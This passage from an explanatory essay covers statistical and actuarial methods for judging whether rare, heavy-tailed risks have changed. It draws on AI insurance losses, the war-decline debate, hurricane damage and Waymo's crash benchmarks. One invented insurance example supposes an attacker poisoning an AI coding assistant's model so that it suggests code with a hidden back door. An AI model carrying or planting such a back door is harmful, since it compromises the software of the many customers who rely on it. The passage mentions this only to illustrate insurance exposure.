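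excess charge = incidents above the cap per unit of exposure × mean amount by which they exceed it

The insurer's own record has one such incident in 150 million uses, with an excess of $20 million, which gives a charge of $133,000 per million uses. But an estimate from a single incident is hardly better than the figure the cap was meant to replace. Pooling data from many insurers gives a steadier estimate. If the pool has 30 incidents above $1 million in 3 billion uses, with a mean excess of $6 million, the charge is $60,000 per million uses.

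The table shows each step for all five years. The first two rows are in millions of dollars, and the others are in thousands of dollars per million uses.

| Step | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Change, Year 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported so far | 1.98 | 2.64 | 3.20 | 23.40 | 2.40 | −90% |
| Estimated final cost | 1.98 | 2.90 | 4.22 | 26.73 | 9.50 | −64% |
| Per million uses | 198 | 182 | 176 | 668 | 158 | −76% |
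| In Year 5 prices | 241 | 210 | 194 | 702 | 158 | −77% |
| Capped at $1 million | 241 | 210 | 194 | 202 | 158 | −21% |
| With excess charge | 301 | 270 | 254 | 262 | 218 | −17% |

With each incident's loss capped at $1 million, total losses fall 21 percent from Year 4 to Year 5, so Year 4 no longer looks disastrous, nor Year 5 exceptionally good. The large incident still affects this comparison, because its first $1 million makes up an eighth of Year 4's capped total. Leaving it out reduces the fall to 10 percent, the figure found for ordinary losses.

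If even the pooled data contain few large losses, the actuary can fit a power law above the cap and calculate the mean excess from its tail index α. Albrecher and Beirlant give the general formula, which reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) use to price this kind of cover. For losses between a cap M and an upper limit T,

expected excess per incident = ∫ P(severity > x) dx, from x = M to x = T

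Multiplying this by the frequency of incidents gives the charge. With the pool's 10 incidents above $1 million per billion uses, the charge per million uses is:

| α | No upper limit | Upper limit of $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 1.2 | $50,000 | $24,000 |
| 1.1 | $100,000 | $28,000 |
| 0.7 | infinite | $54,000 |

Without a policy limit, a small error in α can double the charge. A limit makes the charge finite for any α and much less sensitive to it, but only because the insurer stops paying at the limit, here $25 million, and someone else bears the harm above it.

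### What a capped comparison leaves out

The last row of the five-year table includes the same excess charge in every year, so the 17 percent fall depends on the assumption that large losses were equally likely and equally severe throughout. If the service had moved into riskier work and the true charge had doubled to $120,000 in Year 5, the expected loss would have risen by 6 percent. If the developer had fixed the fault behind the $20 million incident, the expected loss might have fallen by much more than 17 percent. The capped losses would be the same in both cases. Because capped losses are evidence only about ordinary incidents, an analyst who publishes a capped comparison should state the cap and the excess charge next to it.

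The cap also has to apply to whole incidents, because a fault that cost 10,000 customers $5,000 each would never reach a cap on individual claims. Reinsurers commonly deal with this in catastrophe cover by treating all claims from one event as a single claim, as Albrecher and Beirlant explain.

Cyber insurance claims show why these details matter. Allianz Commercial (2025), the Allianz division that insures businesses, received about 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, in line with a year earlier. Severity fell by more than 50 percent, and the number of claims above €1 million fell by about 30 percent. Severity may have fallen partly because large claims cost less, but also because claims from the latest half-year are only months old. The comparison is fair only if the earlier claims were valued at the same age. The fall in the number of large claims could also be chance. If 30 of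 the earlier claims and 21 of the later ones had exceeded €1 million, a gap at least that wide would occur about a quarter of the time with no change in risk.

### How much weight one year deserves

Even after these adjustments, Year 5 is a single year with a limited number of incidents. Actuaries decide how far to rely on it with a credibility weight Z between 0 and 1. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the basic formula:

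estimate = Z × observation + (1 − Z) × other information

The other information may be the current premium, earlier years or the average for similar customers. If carpenters' recent injuries would justify an insurance rate of $5 and the current rate is $10, Z = 0.4 gives a new rate of $8.

The classical method first asks how many claims would justify Z = 1. A common standard is that the observed number of claims should be within 5 percent of the expected number with 90 percent probability. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with mean n, the standard deviation is √n. A bell curve has 90 percent of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so 5 percent of n has to equal 1.645 × √n, and

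n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

Mahler and Dean acknowledge that the choice of 5 and 90 percent is a matter of judgement. Using 10 percent instead of 5 would lower the standard from 1,082 claims to 271. The standard also applies to a single period. Two periods that each have 1,082 claims on average will differ by more than about 7 percent in one comparison out of ten, even if nothing has changed.

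For total loss, the full-credibility standard is 1,082 × (1 + CV²) claims, where CV is the coefficient of variation of severity. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives an example where severity follows a Pareto distribution that starts at zero. The multiplier 1 + CV² is then 2(α − 1)/(α − 2), which is 4 at α = 3, 22 at α = 2.1, and grows without limit as α approaches 2. If α is 2 or less, no number of claims is enough for full credibility. Capping losses solves this because capped losses always have a finite variance.

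When a record has n claims, fewer than the standard n₀, its classical weight is Z = √(n/n₀). With this weight, the record adds the same amount of random variation to the estimate as is allowed for a record that just meets the standard.

Bühlmann's method sets the weight differently, by minimising the expected squared error of the estimate:

Z = n/(n + k)

Here k is the average variance of a policyholder's results around that policyholder's own true mean, divided by the variance of the true means across policyholders. If the true means differ a lot, k is small and each policyholder's own record counts for more. The same reasoning applies to years if the true risk changes from one to the next. The classical standard ignores such differences. In practice the two methods often give similar weights, and *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) offers a rule of thumb that the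 classical standard is about eight times k, with both measured in claims.

Suppose the invented record has 95 incidents in Year 5 and 272 over the five years, and the ordinary ones cost $100,000 on average with a standard deviation of $170,000. Year 5 would then have these weights, with k taken from Mahler's rule:

| What the insurer estimates | 1 + CV² | Claims for full credibility | Classical Z | Bühlmann Z |
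|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 1,082 | 30% | 41% |
| Total loss, capped | 4 | about 4,300 | 15% | 15% |
| Total loss, uncapped | 53 | about 57,000 | 4% | 1% |

Capped losses in Year 5 were $158,000 per million uses, 23 percent below the average of $205,000 for the four earlier years. Giving Year 5 a weight of 15 percent lowers the insurer's estimate by only 3 percent, to $198,000.

The classical method is designed to keep premiums stable, so it responds slowly to real improvements as well as to luck. Its result is therefore not an estimate of how much safer the service became. A low Z does show that the year's record alone can't support a strong claim in either direction.

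### Airline deaths weighted by the share of passengers killed

Airline safety researchers have an alternative to capping. The statistician Arnold Barnett measures the death risk per flight, which is the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will be killed:

death risk per flight = sum of the shares of passengers killed, over all flights ÷ number of flights

A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, whether the aircraft carried 30 people or 300. A crash that kills 30 of 300 counts as 0.1, and a flight without deaths counts as 0. Because no crash counts as more than 1, the crash of one full jumbo jet can't dominate a year's total as it can dominate a death toll. The two major accidents behind the rise in airline deaths in 2025 each add at most 1 to that year's total.

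This differs from an arbitrary cap because it measures what someone choosing a flight cares about, the chance of dying on it. That chance doesn't depend on how many others are aboard. A government planning for mass casualties still needs the death toll.

The measure is harder to apply to AI. Passenger aircraft differ in size by a factor of perhaps 50, whereas one AI service may have a thousand users and another a billion. If an analyst weighted each incident by the share of a service's users who were harmed, a fault that harmed every user would count equally for both services. The measure would work better for incidents in separate, similar units, such as driverless-car trips, where the share of occupants killed or injured has a clear meaning.

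### What insurers know about AI losses

All these methods need a table of losses with dates and amounts. No such table is publicly available for AI, and the figures that insurers cite are mostly counts. In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 of the incidents (84 percent) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60 percent) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

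Most incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and the lawsuits are mostly about something other than what a model did to a user. The two sets of data therefore describe mostly different harms, so an analyst can't multiply the frequency of the incidents by the severity of the lawsuits.

The number of lawsuits is uncertain too. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) says the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times as many as in the database RAND used. The mix of claims also differs, with patent and copyright claims making up only 23 percent of Gallagher Re's count.

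Insurers' records miss many AI losses because insurers file them under other categories. Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that AI would not rank among its top 20 causes of loss on current claims data, although businesses ranked it as their second-largest risk. Some losses appear as cyber, crime or product liability claims. Others fall under directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when investors sue executives, such as for exaggerating what their AI can do. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that in many cases AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

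Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types:

- Direct losses, where an AI system's own error does the harm. In one case, a crash victim alleged that a truck's driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot.
- Related losses, where AI is a major factor but the loss comes from something wider, such as misleading statements to investors.
- Accelerated losses, where criminals use AI for fraud or cyberattacks.
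- Dependency losses, where AI didn't cause the event but reliance on it made the event more expensive. When an outage hit a retailer's supply-chain platform, its AI forecasting and warehouse tools stopped too, and staff who had to work on paper picked the wrong products.

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers can't yet track AI claims and that claim categories overlap. For example, a privacy violation by a facial recognition tool could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both. Allianz plans to label claims by cause across all its types of insurance. This will produce better data, but the number of AI claims will probably jump when the labelling starts, just as reports of child sex trafficking rose after the law on reporting them changed. To compare periods fairly, the insurer would need to relabel old claims by the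 same rules.

Changes in what policies cover could instead lower insured losses. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI losses from upcoming policies in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. If an insurer stops covering AI, its AI claims will fall to zero however much harm occurs. Any comparison of insured losses should therefore count as exposure only the AI use that policies still covered.

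Policy limits also cap the losses in insurers' records before any actuary caps them. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Even if such a policy had applied to the whole settlement, the insurer would have recorded no more than about 3 percent of it. Albrecher and Beirlant note that reinsurers, too, often never learn the full size of a loss that exceeds their limit.

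### A book of 10,000 cyber policies

Gen Re, a reinsurer, uses an invented example to separate the losses an insurer can estimate from those it can't. The insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 annual premium and a $2 million limit. Every year about 2 percent of customers have a contained incident, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. The expected annual loss is 200 × $250,000, or $50 million, against $150 million in premiums. The insurer knows this from its own claims, which at about 200 a year are numerous enough to develop, adjust and compare.

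Suppose that 4,000 of the customers write software with the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker has poisoned the assistant's model so that it suggests code containing a hidden back door. No insurer has recorded such an event. Gen Re argues that its probability is therefore unknown, not merely small, and that the insurer can state only a maximum loss of 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

An excess charge for this event would be close to guesswork. If every affected policy paid in full, a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 would add $8 million to the expected loss, and a probability of 1 in 100 would add $80 million, more than all the ordinary losses together. Five years without such an event can't show which probability is right, because the chance of seeing none in that time is 99.5 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

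Gen Re's solution is to limit the loss in the contract. If each policy pays no more than $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the same event costs the insurer at most $400 million, or 267 percent of a year's premiums. Calculating this maximum doesn't require a probability estimate, but it does require knowing which customers depend on which supplier. Without that information, the maximum is $1 billion, because all 10,000 customers might be affected.

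The new wording cuts the insurer's maximum loss by 95 percent, but the back door does as much damage as before, and the customers bear the rest. Anyone who uses insured losses to measure safety should check whether the limits changed between the two periods. Judging how likely an event like the back door is requires catastrophe scenarios and other evidence from outside the claims record.

### When past claims come from systems no longer in use

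Every step in the five-year example assumes that Year 1 is informative about Year 5. But a developer may have replaced its model several times in between, and customers may have moved from asking it questions to letting it make payments. Starting the record later would remove outdated systems but also most of the data. The capped total in the example has a classical credibility of 15 percent with Year 5 alone and 25 percent with all five years.

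Armilla, which sells AI insurance, argues that past claims and court outcomes are inherently backward-looking. It prices policies partly by examining the AI system, including its training data, the setting in which customers use it and the controls around it. It also follows trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. According to CSIS, Munich Re similarly insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself.

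Insurers also have experience covering risks without data. Albrecher and Beirlant explain that insurers combine any claims they have with data on related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes price a risk without a single past loss. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of specialised cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

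Cyber insurance is good evidence that a market can grow before it has good data, but much weaker evidence that its early prices were right. CSIS points out that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, identifies the same lack of information as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with very large possible losses. Evaluating AI systems directly could help fill this gap, but nobody can check whether systems that score well cause smaller losses until enough claims arrive.

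How often a model makes harmful errors can change with the next release, so analysts should estimate frequency mainly from recent years. Older AI claims remain useful longer for estimating development factors and claims inflation, because how long lawsuits take and how much juries award depend more on the courts than on the model. Analysts can also estimate these from other kinds of liability insurance with much longer records.

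## Testing whether frequency or severity has changed

Capping makes ordinary losses comparable, but it can't show whether very large incidents have become rarer or less severe. An analyst has to test frequency and severity separately, instead of comparing totals, to find that out. The available methods work well for common incidents but much less well for rare catastrophes. Researchers who study war have tried most of these methods on similar records and reached different conclusions.

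### Counting incidents above fixed thresholds

The exceedance count is the number of incidents above a fixed severity threshold, so no single incident can dominate it. The analyst can compare the counts for two periods with the coin test used earlier for all incidents, and repeat the test at several thresholds. In this made-up example, both periods have the same exposure.

| Loss above | First period | Second period | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
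|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 400 | 390 | 75% |
| $10,000 | 120 | 84 | 1.4% |
| $100,000 | 36 | 18 | 2% |
| $1 million | 10 | 6 | 45% |

The number of incidents hardly changed, but the number above $10,000 fell by 30 percent and the number above $100,000 fell by half. Incidents above $1 million also fell, but there are only 16 of them, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

The analyst should fix the thresholds before looking at the data. Testing four thresholds gives four chances of finding a significant fall by luck. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5 percent cutoff by four and require a probability below 1.25 percent at each threshold. None of the falls in the table passes that test. If the analyst had named $10,000 as the main threshold in advance, the fall there would have counted as significant at the 5 percent level. The correction is somewhat too strict because the four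 tests overlap, since every incident above $100,000 is also above $10,000. Thresholds should also be in constant prices, since inflation would otherwise push more incidents above them.

### Comparing severities

Of the incidents above $1,000, 30 percent exceeded $10,000 in the first period and 21.5 percent in the second. Chance would produce a difference this large only 0.7 percent of the time, so incidents probably became milder. The share above $10,000 would also have fallen if the database had started to record more small incidents, but the number above $10,000 would then have stayed the same.

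An analyst who doesn't want to assume any particular distribution can shuffle the data:

1. Pool the incidents from both periods.
2. Assign them to the two periods at random, keeping the original number in each.
3. Calculate the difference in whatever measure of severity was chosen beforehand, such as the median or the share above a threshold.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

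This assumes that incidents are independent and that the database recorded them in the same way throughout.

For the most severe incidents, the natural comparison is between tail indexes. If the estimates α̂₁ and α̂₂ come from k₁ and k₂ tail incidents, the test statistic is

z = (α̂₁ − α̂₂) ÷ √(α̂₁²/k₁ + α̂₂²/k₂)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. A rise in α from 1.2 to 1.5 would halve the mean severity of an exact power law, from 6 to 3 times the smallest loss. But detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 315 tail incidents in each period, more than most AI records are likely to have.

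### The claim that war has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined and that we may be living in "the most peaceable era in our species' existence". Part of his evidence is the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, disputed the part about war. They compiled 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and estimated a tail index of about 0.67. With an index that low, the mean death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. Most of their case against a trend rests on how rare huge wars are. In a later reply to critics, reprinted in Taleb's book, they put the average wait for a conflict that kills at least 10 million people at 136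 years. If such wars arrive at a constant rate, about 60 percent of the gaps between them will last 70 years or more.

Taleb's rule is to wait three times the average interval between events before making any scientific claim about a decline, which is the rule of three applied to waiting times. The table applies this rule to the intervals in the 2015 paper, where the interval for the 10 million threshold is 133 years instead of 136. The last two columns scale past deaths to the 2015 world population.

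| Deaths, at least | Average wait | Quiet years needed | Average wait, scaled | Quiet years needed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24 | 71 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 million | 34 | 102 | 13 | 40 |
| 5 million | 93 | 279 | 35 | 105 |
| 10 million | 133 | 399 | 52 | 157 |
| 50 million | 346 | 1,037 | 104 | 312 |

These numbers depend on a constant rate of war over two thousand years, which the paper's own data make doubtful. At a constant rate, the waits between wars should differ from their mean by about 0.74 times that mean, on average. In the data the figure is 0.9 to 1.5, so the wars are more clustered than they would be at a constant rate. One likely reason is that historians recorded fewer of the ancient wars. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this gap and claim a constant rate only for roughly the last 500 years.

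In their abstract, they describe the results as at variance with a decline in violence, but they write later that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. Only the second statement follows from the waiting times. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat supposes that the rate of huge wars fell in 1945 from one every 100 years to one every 500. He writes that it would take hundreds of years to detect the change from the sizes and dates of wars alone. Even after 300 years at the new rate, the chance of having had no such war would be only 55 percent.

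In *Pinker versus Taleb*, Spagat (2017) adds that a test of the whole record can miss a recent change. Suppose a fair coin gives 250 heads in 500 tosses, then someone bends it and it gives 35 heads in the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses shows nothing unusual, since a fair coin would give a total at least that uneven about 40 percent of the time. For the last 50 tosses alone, the figure is 0.7 percent. According to Fagan, Knight and colleagues, Spagat and Pinker made the same point in a published reply to Cirillo and Taleb in 2016, arguing that nobody can conclude that war did not change after 1945 without comparing the periods before and after.

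Pinker had already answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence*, which describes the long peace as a fact about the past, not a forecast. He also accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, so he doesn't claim that the world is safer overall. This is the same distinction between frequency and expected loss made earlier.

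### Simulating a process that never changed

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) makes the comparison that Spagat asked for. The data are 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law with α = 0.53 (Clauset reports the exponent of the density, 1.53). Comparing total deaths would be close to useless with a tail that heavy, so Clauset counts large wars instead. These are the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 deaths, and the Second World War counts as one of them despite its 16.6 million battle deaths.

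| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were half as frequent after 1939 as they were from 1823 to 1939. In the coin test, adjusted for the different lengths of the periods, chance produces a gap this large about 20 percent of the time. If the comparison starts in 1914, the figure falls to 0.3 percent. But anyone who picks 1914–1939 as the baseline already knows how violent it was, so the second result is much weaker evidence of a change than 0.3 percent suggests.

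Clauset instead simulates what an unchanged process would produce:

1. Keep the years in which the 95 wars began.
2. Give each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, so that size cannot depend on date.
3. Count the large wars over time.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often a pattern like the real one appears.

Of these artificial histories, 62 percent included a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and 11 percent included a period as violent as 1914–1939. Drawing war sizes from the record would distort a comparison of totals, but it doesn't affect counts above a threshold.

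The 62 percent is so high partly because the quiet stretch can fall anywhere in the 181 years. If it has to be the last 64 years, the coin test gives a probability of about 10 percent for five or fewer large wars. The relevant figure depends on whether the analyst chose the period before or after seeing the data. Someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons or the United Nations would prevent large wars could fairly use 10 percent. For someone who noticed the quiet decades afterwards and then looked for an explanation, 62 percent is closer to the right benchmark. The same distinction applies between a developer who announces a safety measure and then counts incidents, and one who notices a good year and then attributes it to a safety measure.

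Clauset also extended the simulations beyond 2003. If large wars continue at the post-war pace, it will take about another 100 years before the long peace can be distinguished from chance. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

None of this shows that the risk of war stayed the same. If the frequency of large wars had halved in 1940, the coin test would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting it. The counts are compatible with anything from a fall of 86 percent to a rise of about a third, so they don't rule out a very large change, although Clauset writes that any change cannot have been dramatic. Spagat similarly objects that Clauset's test starts from the hypothesis of no change and keeps it unless the data contradict it, but a hypothesis of steady decline would probably be consistent with the same data.

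### Searching for the date of a change

If nobody knows when a change might have happened, the analyst can test every possible date, but this makes false alarms much more likely. In a long record, an analyst who tests every split in the middle 70 percent and keeps the one with the lowest p-value needs that p-value to be below about 0.3 percent, not 5 percent, to hold the overall false-alarm rate to 5 percent.

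Changepoint methods build this correction into the search. They divide the record into segments and choose the division that minimises

misfit within the segments + penalty for the number of changepoints

Adding a changepoint nearly always improves the fit, so without a penalty the method would split the record into many tiny segments. A common penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of observations.

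Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, first checked whether changepoint methods work on heavy-tailed data. They simulated 600 observations whose tail index changed from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the standard methods failed to find exactly one change, and many found more than ten. One of the two best methods located real changes accurately but also found many when there were none. The other was usually correct when it found no change. The researchers therefore trusted a date only if both methods found it.

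In the Correlates of War data, which here include civil and colonial wars, both methods found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Across all the data, the researchers found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. They found none in wars between groups other than states, which is reassuring because it shows the method doesn't find changes everywhere.

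This supports a real change after the Second World War, but not quite the one Pinker describes. The study found a violent period with a different pattern on each side of it, and did not test whether wars since 1950 are milder than those of the 19th century. It used the order in which the wars started but not the time between them, so it tested severity and not frequency. Because it combined different types of war, a shift towards civil wars, which tend to be smaller, could look like a change in severity.

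Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also found a change, with 1950 as the most likely date. They looked only at wars between states, as Clauset did, but modelled the sizes of all of these wars instead of just the largest. This uses more of the data, but the conclusion about the largest wars depends partly on how the smaller ones changed. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the date of the change could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

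Two papers add outside information to get more from the same record. *Pi-Change* (2026) lets the analyst specify likely dates of change in advance, here 1914 and 1939, and its results support the long peace. But everyone knows what happened in those years, so the dates are not independent of the data. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with how often the term "anti-war" appears in books. This requires a strong assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same moment for the same reason.

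In AI incident data, a changepoint may only reflect a new reporting law or a new model for grading severity. The analyst should list the dates of such changes before searching for changepoints.

### Dividing deaths by world population

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) used data on 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. For each possible turning point, it compared the proportion of wars above various sizes before and after, and calculated a probability that the proportion had fallen. When size was the number of deaths, the average probability across sizes never exceeded 0.37. When size was deaths divided by the world population at the time, the average was above 0.66 from 1940 onwards, and 1947 was the most likely turning point.

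Both figures are probably too cautious. The average for actual deaths includes a threshold of 1,000, which every war in the data meets, so the probability of a decline at that threshold is always zero. Leaving it out would raise 0.37 to about 0.42. The method also compares the earlier wars with all wars combined, rather than with the later wars alone, which hides part of any difference. If 20 of 200 earlier wars and 10 of 200 later ones were large, a direct comparison would give a 97 percent probability of a decline, but van Weezel's method would give about 84 percent.

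Still, the reversal comes mainly from population growth. A war that killed a million people would have killed 56 of every 100,000 people alive in 1914, but only 14 of every 100,000 in 2015, so the same war appears 75 percent less severe. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes that everyone contributes equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Van Weezel divides by population because the result approximates an average person's risk of dying in battle. Both are right about their own question, since the average person's risk can fall while wars remain just as likely and just as deadly.

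For AI, dividing the number of incidents by exposure is a separate step from dividing the number of people harmed in each incident by the number of users. The second step would make a fault that harms 10,000 people look milder every year that the service grows.

### What the researchers disagree about

| Analysis | What it compares | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | Waits between huge wars | Constant rate over centuries | 70 quiet years are not unusual |
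| Clauset | Number of large wars between states | Size does not depend on date | Consistent with no change |
| Fagan and colleagues | Sizes of wars in order | Changes are sudden | Changes around 1910 and 1950 |
| Nygård and colleagues | Sizes of all wars between states | One model describes small and large wars | Change most likely in 1950 |
| Van Weezel | Share of wars above various sizes | Wars are independent | Decline only relative to population |

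Everyone in this dispute accepts that large wars between states have been rarer since 1945. The changepoint studies don't strictly contradict Clauset, because the typical size of wars can change without a detectable change in the number of very large ones.

Taleb's deeper disagreement with Pinker and Spagat is about what counts as evidence. Taleb argues that a claim that war has declined must pass a significance test on the sizes and dates of wars before anyone builds a theory on it. He notes that the historian Henry Buckle saw a decline in war in the mid-19th century, after nearly forty years of peace, and that the century that followed was the most murderous in history. Pinker and Spagat would also count other developments as evidence, such as the end of conscription in many countries, lower military spending relative to the economy, and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. Spagat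 compares this to a losing sports team that starts to win after hiring a new coach and better players. He argues that it would be foolish to forecast the team's next season from its results alone.

Spagat is right that such evidence matters, especially when the record is too short to settle anything. But it has to include developments that raise the risk as well as those that lower it. Clauset mentions nationalism and the collapse of alliances, and military technology is another. Even then, knowing that a team has a new coach doesn't show how many more games it will win. Similarly, knowing that a developer has added safeguards while giving its systems more access and more difficult work doesn't show how much the risk has changed.

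### How long a trend in hurricane losses takes to detect

A real trend in disaster losses could take centuries to detect. *Emergence timescales for detection of anthropogenic climate change in US tropical cyclone loss data* (Crompton, Pielke and McAneney, 2011) uses projections of how global warming would change Atlantic hurricanes to estimate how long the effect would take to show up in US losses, adjusted for growth in prices, population and wealth. The estimates range from 120 to 550 years, depending on the climate model, and a combination of 18 models gives 260 years. Because the calculation assumes an increase, a test that found no trend during that time would be wrong.

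Other climate models give shorter times. Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, found that damage increased in three of four models, and that the trends emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years. He also found that the probabilities of different amounts of damage shifted appreciably after as little as 25 years. An insurer that waited for a statistically significant trend could therefore charge too little for decades.

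Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019) argued that the trend is already visible. In *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900–2018*, they expressed each hurricane's damage as the area that would have to lose all its wealth to produce the same loss. On this measure, the frequency of the most damaging hurricanes had risen at a rate of 330 percent per century. They reported that the increase also appears in conventionally adjusted losses when only the largest events are counted. Pielke has since objected that their loss data combine two sources, and that the one used for recent decades counts damage more broadly. If so, part of the increase comes from a change in what was counted. Exceedance counts can reveal a change that totals hide, but they are no less vulnerable than totals to inconsistent records.

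### What quiet years and catastrophes are worth as evidence

A significance test either rejects the hypothesis of no change or doesn't. Bayes' rule shows instead how far each observation should shift the balance between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe on average either once in 10 years or once in 100. The probability of a year without one is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, at the higher rate and e^(−0.01), or 99 percent, at the lower rate. One year without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.09 to 1. A year with a catastrophe has a probability of 9.5 percent at the higher rate and 1 percent at the lower rate.

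| Observation | Hypothesis it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 quiet years | One in 100 years | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 quiet years | One in 100 years | 2.5 to 1 |
| 33 quiet years | One in 100 years | about 20 to 1 |
| One year with a catastrophe | One in 10 years | 9.6 to 1 |

Someone who starts undecided would give the safer hypothesis a probability of 57 percent after three quiet years. If the next year brought a catastrophe, the probability would drop to 12 percent. It takes about 25 quiet years to cancel out one year with a catastrophe. Taleb's asymmetry between falls and rises in war deaths is sound to this extent.

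The calculation compares two constant rates, though, and a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that the risk has risen. Suppose one occurs after 10 quiet years. The annual rate may have just increased from one in 100 to one in 10, or it may have been one in 10 all along and the quiet years were luck. The catastrophe is equally likely under both explanations, so only the quiet years can distinguish them, and they favour a rise by just 2.5 to 1. If a sudden rise seemed unlikely to begin with, the system was probably always more dangerous than it looked.

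Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence of safety when use is growing, provided that the risk comes from use. Suppose the two rates apply to the first year's level of use, and use triples in each of the next two years. The three years then contain as much exposure as 13 years at the original level. If no catastrophe occurred, the evidence would favour the safer hypothesis by 3.2 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 if use had stayed constant. That is still fairly weak evidence, and the calculation assumes that people keep using the system for the same kinds of work.

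## Two published claims of improvement examined

Two claims from 2026 are detailed enough to check in this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Trout and colleagues report that incidents per use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fell by about 80 percent in two years. The percentages are almost the same, but Waymo has much better data.

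### How Waymo built its comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes this mileage voluntarily. Its crash data come from reports required by the US road safety regulator, so unlike the AIID's vehicle incidents, they don't depend on press coverage. The headline figure counts crashes in which a Waymo car in traffic hit something or was hit and someone inside or outside the car was injured, regardless of fault. The published rates imply about 183 such crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, which would mean 1,024 crashes over the same distance.

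Waymo calculates the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own record is for one driver, so the benchmark has to be too.
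3. It raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, on a national estimate, never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In *Dynamic benchmarks*, which used data from 20 million of Waymo's miles, this raised San Francisco's human crash rates by 10 to 47 percent, depending on severity.

The last two steps mostly increase Waymo's estimated reduction. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate drops to about 2.56 and the reduction shrinks from 82 to 74 percent. Then dividing the human rate in every city by 1.47, the largest San Francisco adjustment, still leaves a 61 percent reduction.

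The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash two thirds as often as the whole population. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's reduction would be about 73 percent.

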